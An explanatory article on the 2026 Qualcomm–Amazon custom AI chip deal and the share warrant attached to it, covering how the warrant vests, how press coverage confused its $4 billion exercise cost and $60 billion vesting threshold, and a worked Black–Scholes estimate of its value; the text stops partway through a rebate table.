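# Qualcomm's share warrant for Amazon: how a customer earns stock by buying AI chips

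## What did Qualcomm and Amazon agree, and what is a warrant?

On 8 September 2026 Qualcomm, the San Diego company best known for smartphone chips, announced that it would work with Amazon on several generations of custom chips, which are designed with or for one customer. The chips are for inference, which means running AI models after they have been trained. The companies will also develop optical links, which carry data between machines as light, at speeds of up to 1.6 terabits per second and eventually higher. In a regulatory filing, Qualcomm disclosed that it had issued a warrant to an Amazon affiliate, which gives the affiliate the right to buy up to 25 million new Qualcomm shares at $161.26 each until September 2036. Amazon earns that right in stages, as it signs agreements with Qualcomm and orders and pays for chips and related technology.

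Qualcomm's (2026) press release describes the chips and the optics but does not mention the warrant. The company's law firm, Sidley (2026), presents the warrant as part of the same collaboration. At an investor conference that day, Qualcomm's finance chief, Akash Palkhiwala, also described a "landmark deal" with two parts, a commercial engagement and a stock warrant, according to Fierce Network's *Qualcomm pivots toward data centers with Amazon custom-silicon deal* (2026).

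### How a warrant works

A warrant gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy new shares from the company that issued it, at a fixed price until a set date. Exchange-traded call options work in much the same way, except that the shares already exist and come from another investor.

Suppose a small company gives a customer a warrant for 100 shares at $10 each, good for ten years, and the shares now trade at $15. The $10 is the exercise price. To use the whole warrant, or "exercise" it, the customer pays 100 × $10 = $1,000, the aggregate exercise price, and receives shares that would sell for $1,500. The gain is the warrant's intrinsic value:

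intrinsic value = (share price − exercise price) × number of shares = ($15 − $10) × 100 = $500

If the shares drop to $8, the intrinsic value is zero rather than minus $200, because the customer can wait or let the warrant lapse. The warrant is still worth something, since the shares may rise above $10 again before the ten years are up. The warrant's fair value is an estimate that includes this chance.

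A company that wants something in return can attach conditions. For example, 20 of the 100 shares might become available when the customer signs a supply contract, and 20 more each time it pays for another $1,000 of goods. Each block of 20 shares is called a tranche, and it vests when the customer meets its condition. If the customer signs, buys $2,000 of goods and then switches to another supplier, 60 shares have vested and the other 40 never will.

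Some warrants also allow cashless exercise, in which the customer pays nothing and receives fewer shares, worth the intrinsic value in total. In the example, that is $500 ÷ $15, or about 33 shares. The customer still gains $500, but the company receives no money and issues about a third as many shares.

The existing shareholders bear the cost through dilution, the fall in their share of the company when it issues new stock. If the small company had 900 shares before the exercise, an investor with 90 of them owned 10%. After a full exercise for cash, there are 1,000 shares and the investor owns 9%; after a cashless exercise, the investor owns about 9.6%. The drop from 10% to 9% overstates the investor's financial loss, because the company also receives $1,000 from the customer. At $15 a share, the company was worth $13,500 before the exercise. The cash raises that to $14,500, or $14.50 for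 each of the 1,000 shares, so each existing share loses 50 cents in value.

For Amazon, the figure that corresponds to the $1,000 is 25 million × $161.26, or about $4.03 billion. That is what Amazon would pay for all the shares, not what the warrant is worth. Much of the coverage confused the two. Reuters' *Qualcomm strikes AI chip deal with Amazon* refers to "warrants worth about $4 billion", and in an earlier version of the story Anhata Rooprai wrote that Amazon would get the right to about $4 billion in shares in exchange for $60 billion in business. The $60 billion is the full-vesting threshold, the total of payments at which the last shares vest, and Amazon has not placed an order of that size. Palkhiwala spoke of a potential revenue opportunity of "up to" $60 billion.

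### Why Qualcomm wanted this customer

Qualcomm still depends on phone chips, and its revenue from them is falling. Qualcomm (2026) reported in July that handset chip revenue for the quarter to 28 June fell 20% from a year earlier to $5.09 billion, about 60% of its chip sales. In the same quarter, revenue rose 61% for car chips and 9% for chips in other connected devices, but these gains totaled about $750 million, less than the $1.24 billion drop in handset revenue. The handset decline steepened to 26% in the September quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Handset Revenue Falls 26% in Fiscal Fourth Quarter* (2026).

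Cristiano Amon, Qualcomm's chief executive, pointed to a difficult market for memory chips and other supplies, which may improve. Qualcomm is also losing Apple as a customer, probably for good. Apple has long bought Qualcomm's modems, the chips that connect a phone to the cellular network, but is moving to its own. Reuters lists the eventual end of that business, rising component costs and weak phone demand among the pressures pushing Qualcomm to look for other markets.

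Data centers are the largest of those markets, and Qualcomm has failed there once. In November 2017 it launched a server processor, the Centriq 2400, which Google, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Microsoft endorsed (Qualcomm, 2017). A Google vice president welcomed the chip as a sign that its Arm-based design was now "a viable alternative" for some data centers. The following year Qualcomm cut about 280 jobs in its data-center unit. According to BloombergQuint's *Qualcomm Is Said to Cut Up to Half of Jobs in Data-Center Unit*, the company had promised shareholders lower costs and had concluded that it would take too long to gain ground, mainly against Intel.

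Qualcomm then laid off another 269 people, most of them in the same business. DatacenterDynamics, citing The Information, reported that the unit had roughly 1,000 staff early in 2018 and about 50 after the cuts. Qualcomm had by then spent hundreds of millions of dollars on server chips, according to CRN's *Qualcomm Confirms 269 Layoffs As Data Center Ambitions Fade*. It never formally announced an exit, but Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm Leaves Centriq 2400 Server Chip to the Chinese* judged that cuts on this scale amounted to one. Friendly statements from three very large buyers had not kept the business going, so there is some reason to give more weight to what Amazon pays for than to what its executives said in September.

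Qualcomm returned to the data-center business by buying Alphawave, which specializes in circuits that move data at high speed between chips and between machines. It completed the $2.4 billion purchase in December 2025, and Alphawave's founder, Tony Pialis, now runs Qualcomm's data-center business. Alphawave also brought customers, since it had been licensing its designs to companies that were building their own chips. Amon told investors that talks with these companies sped up once Qualcomm owned Alphawave, because Qualcomm had the manufacturing capacity and supply chain to make customers willing to rely on it for large volumes.

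He said so at the company's investor day on 24 June 2026, where Qualcomm set out the plan that the Amazon deal fits into. Qualcomm gave a date for the first revenue from each of four product lines, according to the event's official transcript (Qualcomm, 2026). Qualcomm's fiscal year ends in late September, so fiscal 2027 began a few weeks after the Amazon announcement. In the table, a hyperscaler is a company that runs very large cloud data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Meta.

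| Product line | First revenue | Customers mentioned in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity (from Alphawave) | Fiscal 2026 | One unnamed leading hyperscaler, among others |
| Custom silicon | First quarter of fiscal 2027 | Two unnamed hyperscalers |
| AI accelerators (inference chips) | Second half of fiscal 2027 | HUMAIN of Saudi Arabia; Microsoft |
| Server processors | Second half of fiscal 2028 | Meta |

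The targets of $5 billion in fiscal 2027 and more than $15 billion in fiscal 2029 were steep for a company with little data-center revenue. That day, Qualcomm (2026) raised its fiscal 2029 goal for all revenue outside handsets from $22 billion to $40 billion. The earlier goal included no data-center business, so data centers account for most of the increase. Handsets would shrink to about a third of chip revenue. Fortune (2026) reported that Qualcomm's shares rose as much as 15% that day but had lost most of the gain by Friday in a wider sell-off of technology stocks.

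Qualcomm did not confirm that it had orders to cover its first target in full. Palkhiwala said in his presentation that two hyperscalers "at global scale" would drive at least $1 billion of revenue in fiscal 2027, which some analysts took to mean $1 billion between them. He clarified in the question session that each would bring in more than $1 billion, and that custom silicon would be by far the largest part of the $5 billion. When a Goldman Sachs analyst asked whether Qualcomm already had orders for the full amount, Palkhiwala said only that he had high confidence in the forecast. Amon said Qualcomm had secured the silicon wafers and memory it needed, but these supplier commitments do not show that customers have placed orders.

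Amazon is very likely one of the two. Brendan Burke inferred this in Futurum's *Qualcomm Lands $60 Billion Custom Silicon and 1.6T Optics Deal with AWS* (AWS is Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud arm), and the dates support him. In April, Qualcomm (2026) told investors that custom silicon for "a leading hyperscaler" was on track to ship later in the year. In September, Palkhiwala said that Amazon's chips were in production and would bring in revenue starting in the December quarter. That is the first quarter of fiscal 2027, when custom silicon sales were due to start.

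If the inference is right, the September announcement named a customer that the June targets already included, and the expected revenue should not be added to them. Another Futurum analyst, Daniel Newman, read it differently. He told Fierce Network that the $15 billion target had depended on one anchor customer, Meta, and now had two. In the transcript, however, Palkhiwala attributed the $15 billion to a variety of customers and products, and the largest part of the fiscal 2027 forecast to custom silicon for two hyperscalers that he did not name. Bob O'Donnell of TECHnalysis Research told Reuters that the deal was the kind of reassurance Qualcomm needed to show that its ambitions were within reach.

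### What the companies did not disclose

Burke noted that the press release contains no product names, volumes or delivery schedule. It also doesn't describe the work Qualcomm will be paid to do. At the investor day, Pialis described custom silicon as a range of services. Qualcomm takes a customer's specifications and may write part of the chip's logic, or it may convert an existing design into chiplets, smaller pieces of silicon that work together in one package. It then uses its manufacturing experience to raise the yield, the proportion of chips that work.

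Amazon could want any of this. It already designs its own processors and AI chips, Graviton and Trainium, and its custom-chip business was running at more than $25 billion a year by the end of June. Burke thinks Amazon may keep control of the architecture and buy design help, chiplets and licensed technology from Qualcomm, or it may deploy chips derived from Qualcomm's inference technology. That technology stacks memory on top of the processor to cut the time and power spent moving data. He points out that Qualcomm would get very different prices for the two. Palkhiwala had said only that custom silicon in general would earn a gross margin slightly below Qualcomm's average but would raise its operating margin.

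For the optical links, Qualcomm will contribute Alphawave's SerDes circuits, which combine many slow streams of data into one fast stream and separate them at the other end. It will also contribute the signal processors that keep the fast stream readable after traveling through a fiber. In its June product roadmap, Qualcomm (2026) offered such links at 800 gigabits and 1.6 terabits per second, over distances of up to 20 kilometers. Qualcomm's new server processor does not appear in the Amazon announcement. Burke thinks its chances at Amazon are slim because Graviton already does that job.

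Qualcomm will also pay Amazon for cloud services. It plans to run more of its chip-design software on Amazon's cloud, including Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, and hopes this will shorten its design cycles. Qualcomm gave no figure for this spending in the release, so outsiders cannot subtract it from what Amazon pays for chips.

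## What must happen before Amazon can use the warrant?

Of the warrant's 25 million shares, 3.75 million vested when Qualcomm issued it on 3 September 2026, so Amazon could use that part immediately. The other 21.25 million vest in stages as Amazon signs further agreements with Qualcomm, places binding orders and pays for what it buys.

Qualcomm disclosed the terms on 8 September in a Form 8-K, which US-listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to disclose important events between regular reports. The warrant comes under Item 3.02, which covers shares and warrants issued privately. A company of Qualcomm's size must report such an issue once it reaches 1% of the shares outstanding. Qualcomm's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report, gives 1,070 million shares outstanding on 2 November. The warrant's 25 million shares are about 2.3% of that, so Qualcomm had to disclose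 the warrant in a filing, though not in its press release.

The table lists the main terms reported in Inversor Latam's *Qualcomm emitió un warrant a Amazon* (2026) and TMTPost's *高通将向亚马逊发行至多2500万股股票的认股权证*, a Chinese news summary of the 8-K.

| Term | Detail |
|---|---|
| Holder | Amazon.com NV Investment Holdings LLC |
| Shares | Up to 25,000,000 new common shares |
| Exercise price | $161.26 a share |
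| Aggregate exercise price | About $4.03 billion |
| Issued | 3 September 2026 |
| Expires | 3 September 2036 |
| Ways to exercise | For cash, or cashless |
| Vested at issue | 3,750,000 shares (15%) |
| Not yet vested at issue | 21,250,000 shares (85%) |
| Full-vesting threshold | $60 billion of payments |
| Rights before exercise | No vote and no other shareholder rights |

The Amazon company that holds the warrant earns shares through purchases by a different part of Amazon. TMTPost names Amazon Data Services and some of its affiliates as Qualcomm's commercial partners. The products come from Qualcomm Technologies, the subsidiary that runs Qualcomm's chip business.

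### The shares that vested at once

According to TMTPost, the first 3.75 million shares vested because Amazon made an initial purchase commitment, but the article gives no amount for it. Such a commitment is consistent with Palkhiwala's statement that the chips were already in production.

The size of the commitment tied to the first tranche is unclear. That tranche is 15% of the shares, and 15% of $60 billion is $9 billion, but the commitment would be $9 billion only if Qualcomm had awarded the first shares at the same rate as the later ones. Nothing in the reported terms supports that. A supplier may well give a customer a generous first block of shares just for signing, so the commitment could be much smaller.

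The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *高通向亞馬遜發認股權證 獲採購多達600億美元晶片* described the 3.75 million shares as already exercised, which confuses exercise with vesting. To get all of them, Amazon would have to pay Qualcomm $161.26 per share, or about $605 million.

Amazon could also choose cashless exercise. Qualcomm's shares traded at $174.56 during the day on 8 September, according to the same report, or $13.30 above the exercise price. At that price, the vested shares had an intrinsic value of 3.75 million × $13.30, or about $50 million. A cashless exercise would have given Amazon that amount in stock, or about 286,000 shares.

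### How the remaining shares vest

Both TMTPost and Sidley, Qualcomm's law firm, say that vesting depends on certain commercial arrangements, purchase orders and actual purchases. These are stages of an ordinary chip purchase.

Suppose Amazon wants $500 million of a new inference chip. It first signs an agreement with Qualcomm covering the design, price and terms of supply. If the warrant names this arrangement, some shares vest, although Amazon may not yet have agreed to buy any particular quantity. Amazon then places a binding purchase order, and more shares may vest, perhaps many months before delivery. Once Qualcomm delivers the chips and Amazon pays, the $500 million counts toward the $60 billion.

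A signed agreement may lead to no sales, but a binding order gives Qualcomm a legal claim, and a payment gives it money. So how well the warrant protects Qualcomm depends on how many shares vest at each stage. If most of the 21.25 million shares vest on payment, Amazon must be a large customer to earn them, but if many vest on signature, it could earn those and later buy little.

The reported terms give the size of the first tranche, 3.75 million shares, and the total for all the others, 21.25 million. They don't specify how that total is divided among agreements, orders and payments, or how much Amazon must pay to earn each further tranche.

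Payments count if they are for server chips, technology, systems or manufacturing services from Qualcomm Technologies, according to TMTPost. They could therefore count whether Amazon buys Qualcomm's inference technology or only help with its own designs. The list does not name optical links, though they may qualify as technology or systems. It does not include chips for phones and cars either.

Counting manufacturing services could make the $60 billion easier to reach. A company that arranges the production of a customer's chip pays for wafers, memory and packaging, and usually passes these costs on in its price. If Amazon's payments to Qualcomm include such costs, the full payments count toward the $60 billion, even though Qualcomm keeps only a small part of the money. Qualcomm's profit could therefore differ greatly between two $1 billion purchases that earn Amazon the same number of shares.

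According to TMTPost, only purchases that Amazon makes while the warrant is in force count. If Amazon ordered chips in 2035 but paid for them in 2037, the payment would not count, though the order itself might vest some shares. Amazon must also exercise the warrant before it expires, so it would have only weeks to decide on shares that vest in the summer of 2036, compared with ten years for the first tranche.

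### Why the $60 billion is not an order

The filing's terms, as TMTPost and Sidley describe them, do not support the claim in HotHardware's *Qualcomm Strikes Major Amazon AWS Deal For Custom AI Data Center Chips* (Lilly, 2026) that "Amazon commits up to $60 billion in hardware purchases through 2036".

The $60 billion appears in the description of how the shares vest, where "up to" refers to the maximum payments that count toward vesting. Amazon can spend far less and lose only the shares it has not earned. Even under Lilly's wording, Amazon would not have to buy much, because a buyer can meet a commitment to buy "up to" some amount by buying very little.

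The list of conditions also suggests that Amazon has not yet committed itself to $60 billion of purchases. One condition is that Amazon places binding purchase orders. If it had already committed to the full amount, it would have no more orders to place before reaching the threshold, and Qualcomm would have no reason to offer it shares for placing them. Sidley refers too to "actual purchases", meaning those Amazon goes on to make.

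Other outlets made the opposite mistake and treated the figure as a limit on what Amazon may buy. Manufacturing Dive wrote that the purchase agreements were "allowing Amazon to buy a maximum of $60 billion" of products over ten years, and the Hong Kong Economic Journal also called it a ceiling on purchases. But Amazon doesn't need the warrant to buy chips. It can buy more than $60 billion of them if Qualcomm can supply them, but it will earn no more shares after the first $60 billion.

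Headlines omitted the distinction even where the articles made it. Futurum put a "$60 Billion" deal in its title, then explained in the text that the shares vest in tranches. The later version of the Reuters story was more careful than the first, saying that Amazon "could buy up to $60 billion" of chips and related products. The Next Web's *Qualcomm hands Amazon $4B of warrants to build custom silicon for AWS* (2026) came closer to the terms by connecting the figure to vesting, but its title presents the $4 billion as the value of the warrants.

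Spread evenly over ten years, $60 billion would come to $6 billion a year, more than the $5 billion Qualcomm expects from all its data-center customers in fiscal 2027. An investor who reads the $60 billion as an order would be counting on a decade of sales that Amazon has not promised.

### What Amazon would earn at three levels of purchases

The reported terms omit the sizes of the later tranches, so any figure for a partial purchase needs an assumption. The simplest is straight-line vesting, in which all 21.25 million remaining shares vest evenly as Amazon pays. Each $1 billion would then earn about 354,000 shares, or one share for every $2,824. The $500 million chip purchase described above would earn about 177,000 shares, and Amazon would have to pay another $28.6 million to buy them if it exercised the warrant for cash.

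| Payments by September 2036 | Shares vested | Part of the warrant | Cost to exercise for cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75 million | 15% | $605 million |
| $15 billion (straight-line assumption) | 9.06 million | 36% | $1.46 billion |
| $60 billion | 25 million | 100% | $4.03 billion |

The row with no payments also assumes that Amazon signs no further qualifying agreements and places no further orders, because either could vest shares on its own. The row is a lower limit rather than a forecast, since Amazon has already made its initial commitment and Qualcomm is producing the chips. Once payments reach $60 billion, all the shares will have vested, so the straight-line vesting assumption no longer matters. Amazon could hardly pay that much without also signing agreements and placing orders.

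In between, the unknown schedule makes a large difference. Suppose 5 million of the remaining shares vest on agreements and orders that Amazon completes early, and the other 16.25 million vest evenly with payments. At $15 billion, Amazon would have 12.8 million shares, about half of the warrant. If all the remaining shares instead vest with payments, but only after each $20 billion paid, Amazon would still have only the original 3.75 million at $15 billion. It would then have a strong reason to spend the next $5 billion with Qualcomm, because that would earn it about 7 million shares at once.

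Early sales may be well below any of these levels. Palkhiwala's June forecast implies more than $1 billion from Amazon in fiscal 2027, if Amazon is one of the two hyperscalers he left unnamed. If Amazon paid exactly $1 billion a year for ten years, its total would be $10 billion, a sixth of the threshold. On the straight-line assumption, it would then have about 7.3 million shares, and almost 18 million would expire without vesting.

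### How the price and the number of shares could change

The exercise price of $161.26 was about 4% below the market price when the companies announced the deal. The Hong Kong Economic Journal reported that Qualcomm's shares rose 8.7% to reach $183.49 on 8 September, which puts the previous close at about $169.

This doesn't necessarily mean that Qualcomm agreed to a discount. Companies often set a warrant's price at the average market price over the days or weeks before they sign. 97.9 WEVE's *Qualcomm, Amazon to develop custom chips for AI data centers* (2026), an early version of the Reuters story, mentions that the shares had rebounded in August, and when prices are rising, an average of past prices is lower than the latest one. The previous close is also from 4 September, a day after Qualcomm issued the warrant. The accounts of the filing give the price but not how it was set. Either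 way, the companies fixed the price before the public knew of the deal, so Amazon's warrant gained value when the news raised the share price.

A ten-year warrant also needs rules for changes in the shares themselves. TMTPost's summary doesn't cover these, but such clauses are fairly standard. If Qualcomm split each share into two, each new share would trade at about half the old price, and an unadjusted warrant would lose about half its value. The usual clause would turn 25 million shares at $161.26 into 50 million at $80.63, keeping the total exercise price at $4.03 billion.

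Qualcomm pays a dividend every quarter, but a warrant holder without shareholder rights does not receive it. Each payment also takes cash out of the company, which tends to lower the share price slightly and so hurts the holder. Warrants commonly adjust for special dividends and other unusually large distributions, but not for ordinary ones. This gives Amazon some reason to exercise the warrant early for vested shares, but waiting lets it keep its money in the meantime and let the warrant lapse if the shares fall.

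If Qualcomm were taken over, the holder of vested shares would normally receive what other shareholders get, minus the exercise price. For unvested shares, the parties can agree that the buyer takes over the warrant and its conditions, that the shares lapse, or that some or all of them vest at once. If 21.25 million shares vested at once at an offer of $200 a share, Amazon would receive about $823 million for purchases it had never made, and the buyer would have to allow for this in its bid. If the shares lapsed instead, Amazon could lose its reward because of a sale it had no vote on.

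Suppliers also tend to restrict the sale of warrants like this one, often allowing transfers only within the customer's corporate group. Qualcomm would have good reason to want such a limit, because it issued the warrant to give Amazon a financial interest in buying its chips. Amazon would lose that interest if it sold the warrant to an investment fund.

### From exercise to sale

Amazon can't vote on Qualcomm's directors or any other shareholder matter until it exercises the warrant. The shares it then receives carry the same rights as any other shareholder's. All 25 million shares would give it only about 2.3% of the votes.

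Amazon may still need to file with the US antitrust agencies before a large exercise. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, a buyer of voting shares worth more than a threshold (about $134 million in 2026) must notify the agencies and normally wait 30 days before completing the purchase. A warrant carries no voting rights, so the rule generally applies when the holder exercises it, not when the company issues it. Sidley's team on the deal included antitrust lawyers, but Sidley's list of vesting conditions does not include regulatory approval.

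Whether Amazon has to file could depend on how it exercises the warrant. If it paid cash, the 3.75 million vested shares would be worth about $655 million at $174.56 a share, well over the limit. In a cashless exercise, it would receive only $50 million of stock. The law exempts stakes of up to 10% held purely as an investment, but Amazon might find it hard to rely on that exemption because it buys from Qualcomm and designs competing chips.

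Amazon might not be able to sell the shares immediately after exercising the warrant. The SEC restricts the resale of stock that a company issues privately. For a company like Qualcomm, the holder usually has to wait six months, unless the company registers the shares for resale by filing a document with the information that public buyers need. The six months start on the day of exercise if the holder pays cash, but another advantage of a cashless exercise is that the holder can often count the time since the company issued the warrant.

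Qualcomm can complete a registration quickly. It identifies itself on the cover of its annual report as a "well-known seasoned issuer", an SEC category for large companies with a good reporting record, whose registrations take effect as soon as they are filed. Companies often register the largest number of shares a holder could ever receive, here 25 million, to avoid filing again after each tranche. Such a registration would not mean that Amazon had earned the shares or intended to sell them. Amazon would keep the proceeds of any sale, and Qualcomm would receive only the exercise price, and only if Amazon had paid it in cash.

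## Is the warrant worth $4 billion?

No, the $4 billion is what Amazon would pay for the shares. The right to buy them at that price was worth perhaps $1.7 billion when the companies announced the deal, and less after allowing for shares that may never vest.

OODA Loop's *Qualcomm issues Amazon warrants to acquire $4 billion worth of chipmaker's stock* correctly described the $4 billion as the "total investment" Amazon would make, which is the price of 25 million shares at $161.26 each. The headline on the updated Reuters story, which mentions a right to buy about $4 billion in stock, is also accurate. The $4 billion price is easy to mistake for the warrant's value because the exercise price was close to the market price. At the last close before the announcement, about $169, 25 million Qualcomm shares were worth about $4.2 billion, but Amazon would have to pay about $4 billion for them.

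If the warrant were worth $4.03 billion, the right to buy one share would be worth $161.26. Anyone who bought that right and then used it would spend $322.52 in total on a share that was trading at about $169.

### What Amazon would gain at different share prices

The warrant's intrinsic value is the number of vested shares multiplied by the market price minus the exercise price, or zero if the market price is below the exercise price. The exercise price is $161.26, so with all 25 million shares vested, the intrinsic value reaches $4.03 billion only if the share price is $322.52, twice the exercise price.

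In a cashless exercise at $250 a share, Amazon would give up 16.1 million shares, worth the $4.03 billion it owes, and keep 8.9 million. In general:

shares received = N − (N × K ÷ P) = N × (P − K) ÷ P

The table applies both formulas to the full warrant, as if Amazon had already earned every share.

| Share price | Intrinsic value | Shares received in a cashless exercise |
|---|---|---|
| $150 | Nothing | None |
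| $153.54 (morning of 5 November 2026) | Nothing | None |
| $174.56 (during 8 September 2026) | $333 million | 1.9 million |
| $180 | $469 million | 2.6 million |
| $250 | $2.2 billion | 8.9 million |
| $322.52 | $4.03 billion | 12.5 million |

Intrinsic value changes quickly when the share price is close to the exercise price. On 4 November, Qualcomm reported higher revenue and earnings than analysts had expected but gave a weak profit forecast for the next quarter. The next morning its shares were down 11% at $153.54 (Moadel, 2026, *Qualcomm Sinks 11% as Soft Profit Guidance and Handset Slump Overshadow Beat*). That implies a price of around $172 the day before, so the full warrant's intrinsic value would have fallen from roughly $280 million to zero.

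Amazon would have had no reason to exercise any of the warrant that day, because it could have bought Qualcomm shares on the market for almost $8 less than the exercise price. But the warrant still had value, because the shares had almost ten years to rise above that price.

### Why a ten-year right is worth more than its intrinsic value

Suppose Qualcomm shares trade at $170 and have an equal chance of trading at $100 or $240 in ten years. If Amazon exercised now, it would pay $161.26 for a $170 share and gain $8.74. The share would still be worth $170 on average in ten years, but Amazon would bear the loss if the price fell to $100.

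If Amazon waits instead, it can exercise only if the price rises to $240, gaining $78.74, and lose nothing if the price falls to $100. Its average gain is half of $78.74, or $39.37, more than four times the intrinsic value. The extra $30.63 comes entirely from avoiding the $100 outcome, in which a holder who had exercised early would lose $61.26.

A wider range of possible prices makes the right more valuable. If the two outcomes were $50 and $290, the average would still be $170, but the average gain from waiting would rise to $64.37, because Amazon would gain more at the higher price and lose nothing more at the lower one.

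Waiting also lets Amazon keep its money longer. At an interest rate of 4%, it needs to set aside only about $108 today to pay $161.26 in ten years. But Amazon receives no dividends while it waits. Qualcomm (2026) raised its quarterly dividend to $0.92 a share in March, or $3.68 a year, which is about 2.2% of a $170 share price.

### An estimate with the Black–Scholes formula

Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published the standard formula for valuing such a right in 1973, and Robert Merton extended it to shares that pay dividends. It replaces the two outcomes above with a continuous range of possible prices:

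C = S × e^(−qT) × Φ(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × Φ(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S ÷ K) + (r − q + σ² ÷ 2) × T] ÷ (σ × √T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ × √T

C is the value of the right to buy one share, and Φ(d) is the probability that a normally distributed variable with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 is below d. The other symbols are the inputs, given here with illustrative values.

| Symbol | Input | Value |
|---|---|---|
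| S | Share price now | $170 |
| K | Exercise price | $161.26 |
| T | Years to expiry | 10 |
| σ | Volatility | 35% a year |
| r | Interest rate | 4% a year |
| q | Dividend yield | 2.2% a year |

The share price is close to Qualcomm's last closing price before the announcement, $169. Volatility is the standard deviation of the share's return over a year, and 35% corresponds to a typical daily move of about 2.2%.

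The calculation goes as follows:

1. ln(170 ÷ 161.26) = 0.053, and (0.04 − 0.022 + 0.35² ÷ 2) × 10 = 0.793. They add up to 0.845 after rounding.
2. σ × √T = 0.35 × 3.162 = 1.107, so d₁ = 0.845 ÷ 1.107 = 0.764 and d₂ = 0.764 − 1.107 = −0.343.
3. Φ(0.764) = 0.777 and Φ(−0.343) = 0.366.
4. The share price without ten years of dividends is $170 × e^(−0.22) = $136.43. The exercise price in today's money is $161.26 × e^(−0.4) = $108.10.
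5. C = ($136.43 × 0.777) − ($108.10 × 0.366) = about $66.50.

So the right to buy one share is worth about $67. If all 25 million shares were certain to vest, the warrant would be worth about $1.7 billion, around 40% of the $4.03 billion in the headlines.

The $66.50 also splits into the parts described above. Amazon has $8.74 of intrinsic value, the difference between $170 and $161.26, and gains $53.16 from paying the exercise price in ten years rather than now. It loses $33.57 in dividends. The remaining $38.20 is the value of not having to exercise if the shares end up below the exercise price. An investor who looked only at the intrinsic value would miss this protection, which is worth more than four times as much.

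#### How much the estimate depends on volatility

Investors can look up the share price and interest rates, but no one knows how much Qualcomm's shares will move over the next ten years. The prices of exchange-traded options give some guidance because they reflect the volatility traders expect, but the longest-dated options usually expire within about three years. Companies that have to value a long warrant often use the past volatility of their own shares. Qualcomm needs its own estimate of the warrant's fair value for its accounts, and its choice of volatility could easily change the result by a few hundred million dollars.

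The next table shows the estimate at five levels of volatility. The last column uses the share price of 5 November and a slightly shorter time to expiry. It also uses a higher dividend yield, 2.4%, because the same dividend is a larger fraction of a lower price.

| Volatility | Value per share at $170 | Full warrant at $170 | Full warrant at $153.54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $53 | $1.33 billion | $1.04 billion |
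| 30% | $60 | $1.50 billion | $1.20 billion |
| 35% | $67 | $1.66 billion | $1.36 billion |
| 40% | $73 | $1.82 billion | $1.51 billion |
| 45% | $79 | $1.97 billion | $1.65 billion |

Each five-point increase in volatility adds about $160 million to the warrant's value at either price. A drop of 11% in one morning is about five times the typical daily move at 35% volatility, but shares often move sharply when a company reports results, so one such day is little reason to assume higher volatility over ten years.

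When Qualcomm's share price fell on 5 November, the estimate for the full warrant at 35% volatility dropped by nearly a fifth, from about $1.7 billion to $1.4 billion, while the intrinsic value dropped from roughly $280 million to zero.

No choice of volatility would bring the estimate to $4 billion. Under the formula, the right to buy a share cannot be worth more than the price of the share without its dividends, $136.43, so the full warrant cannot be worth more than $3.4 billion. With the other inputs unchanged, the shares would have to trade at about $308 for the warrant to be worth $4.03 billion today.

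The warrant could still pay $4 billion. Qualcomm's shares would have to rise from $170 to $322.52 by September 2036, or about 6.6% a year, which is plausible for a chip company whose new business succeeds. But $4.03 billion in 2036 is worth about $2.7 billion today at a 4% interest rate, and Amazon isn't guaranteed to get it. The $1.7 billion estimate already includes both the chance of such a gain and the chance that the warrant pays nothing.

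#### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes the holder can exercise only on the last day, but Amazon can exercise the warrant for vested shares at any time. That flexibility adds a little value, because Amazon could exercise early to collect dividends if the share price had risen far above $161.26.

The formula also ignores dilution. A common correction multiplies the result by the number of existing shares divided by the number after exercise. With the 1,070 million shares in Qualcomm's annual report, the factor is 1,070 ÷ 1,095, or about 0.98, which lowers the value by about $1.50 a share. The correction may be unnecessary when the market price already reflects the warrant, as it should have since 8 September.

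More importantly, Black and Scholes assumed that the investor can trade freely. An investment bank with the same right could sell it or lock in part of the gain by selling Qualcomm shares short. If the terms prevent Amazon from doing either, it may value the warrant at less than $1.7 billion. That would not reduce the cost to Qualcomm's shareholders, who would still have to give up the same number of shares on the same terms.

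### Allowing for shares that may never vest

The estimates so far assume that all 25 million shares vest. The rights to the 3.75 million shares that vested when the warrant was issued were worth about $250 million, at $66.50 each. The rights to the other 21.25 million are worth nothing if those shares never vest.

A simple way to allow for this is to multiply the unvested shares by the proportion that one expects to vest, here called p:

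value = C × (3.75 million + p × 21.25 million)

If p is 50%, the expected number of vested shares is 3.75 million + 10.625 million, or about 14.4 million, and the warrant is worth about $960 million. Its value rises by about $140 million for each ten-percentage-point increase in p.

If the shares vest evenly with payments, a p of 50% corresponds to $30 billion of purchases, or an average of $3 billion a year. That is about three times the minimum that Qualcomm's forecast probably implies for Amazon in fiscal 2027, so even 50% assumes that Amazon's spending will grow well beyond that minimum. Someone who expected spending to stay at $1 billion a year would use a p of about 17%, which gives about $485 million.

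The vesting date makes little difference to this calculation, because all the shares have the same exercise price and expiry date. Late vesting only stops Amazon from exercising earlier. If Amazon would have waited until 2036 anyway, a right that vests in 2033 pays exactly as much as one that vested in 2026. A share earned in 2033 therefore should not be valued as a three-year right, which would be worth much less.

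But the simple method probably undervalues the warrant, because it treats Amazon's purchases and Qualcomm's share price as unrelated. If Amazon buys tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips, Qualcomm's data-center business will have done well and its shares will probably be higher. If Amazon buys little, the right to buy many of the unvested shares may have been worthless anyway.

An extreme example shows how much this could matter. Suppose Qualcomm's shares will end at either $300 or $100, with equal chances. A vested right pays $138.74 at $300 and nothing at $100, so on average it pays $69.37. If each unvested share also has a 50% chance of vesting, whatever the share price, the average falls to $34.69. But if all the shares vest when the price reaches $300 and none vest at $100, the average is still $69.37, and Amazon loses nothing from the vesting conditions. The real link between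 vesting and the share price is surely weaker than this, since phone sales, interest rates and other customers also move Qualcomm's shares, but a fair estimate for p = 50% would be somewhat above $960 million.

### What the warrant is worth as a rebate

The warrant resembles a discount on Qualcomm's chips, except that Amazon gets it in rights to buy stock. Dividing the warrant's value by the payments that earn it gives the effective rebate:

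effective rebate = value of the vested warrant shares ÷ payments

The table applies this to the full-vesting threshold of $60 billion.

| How the warrant is valued | Value | Effective rebate on $60 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic value at $153.54 a share | Nothing | 0% |
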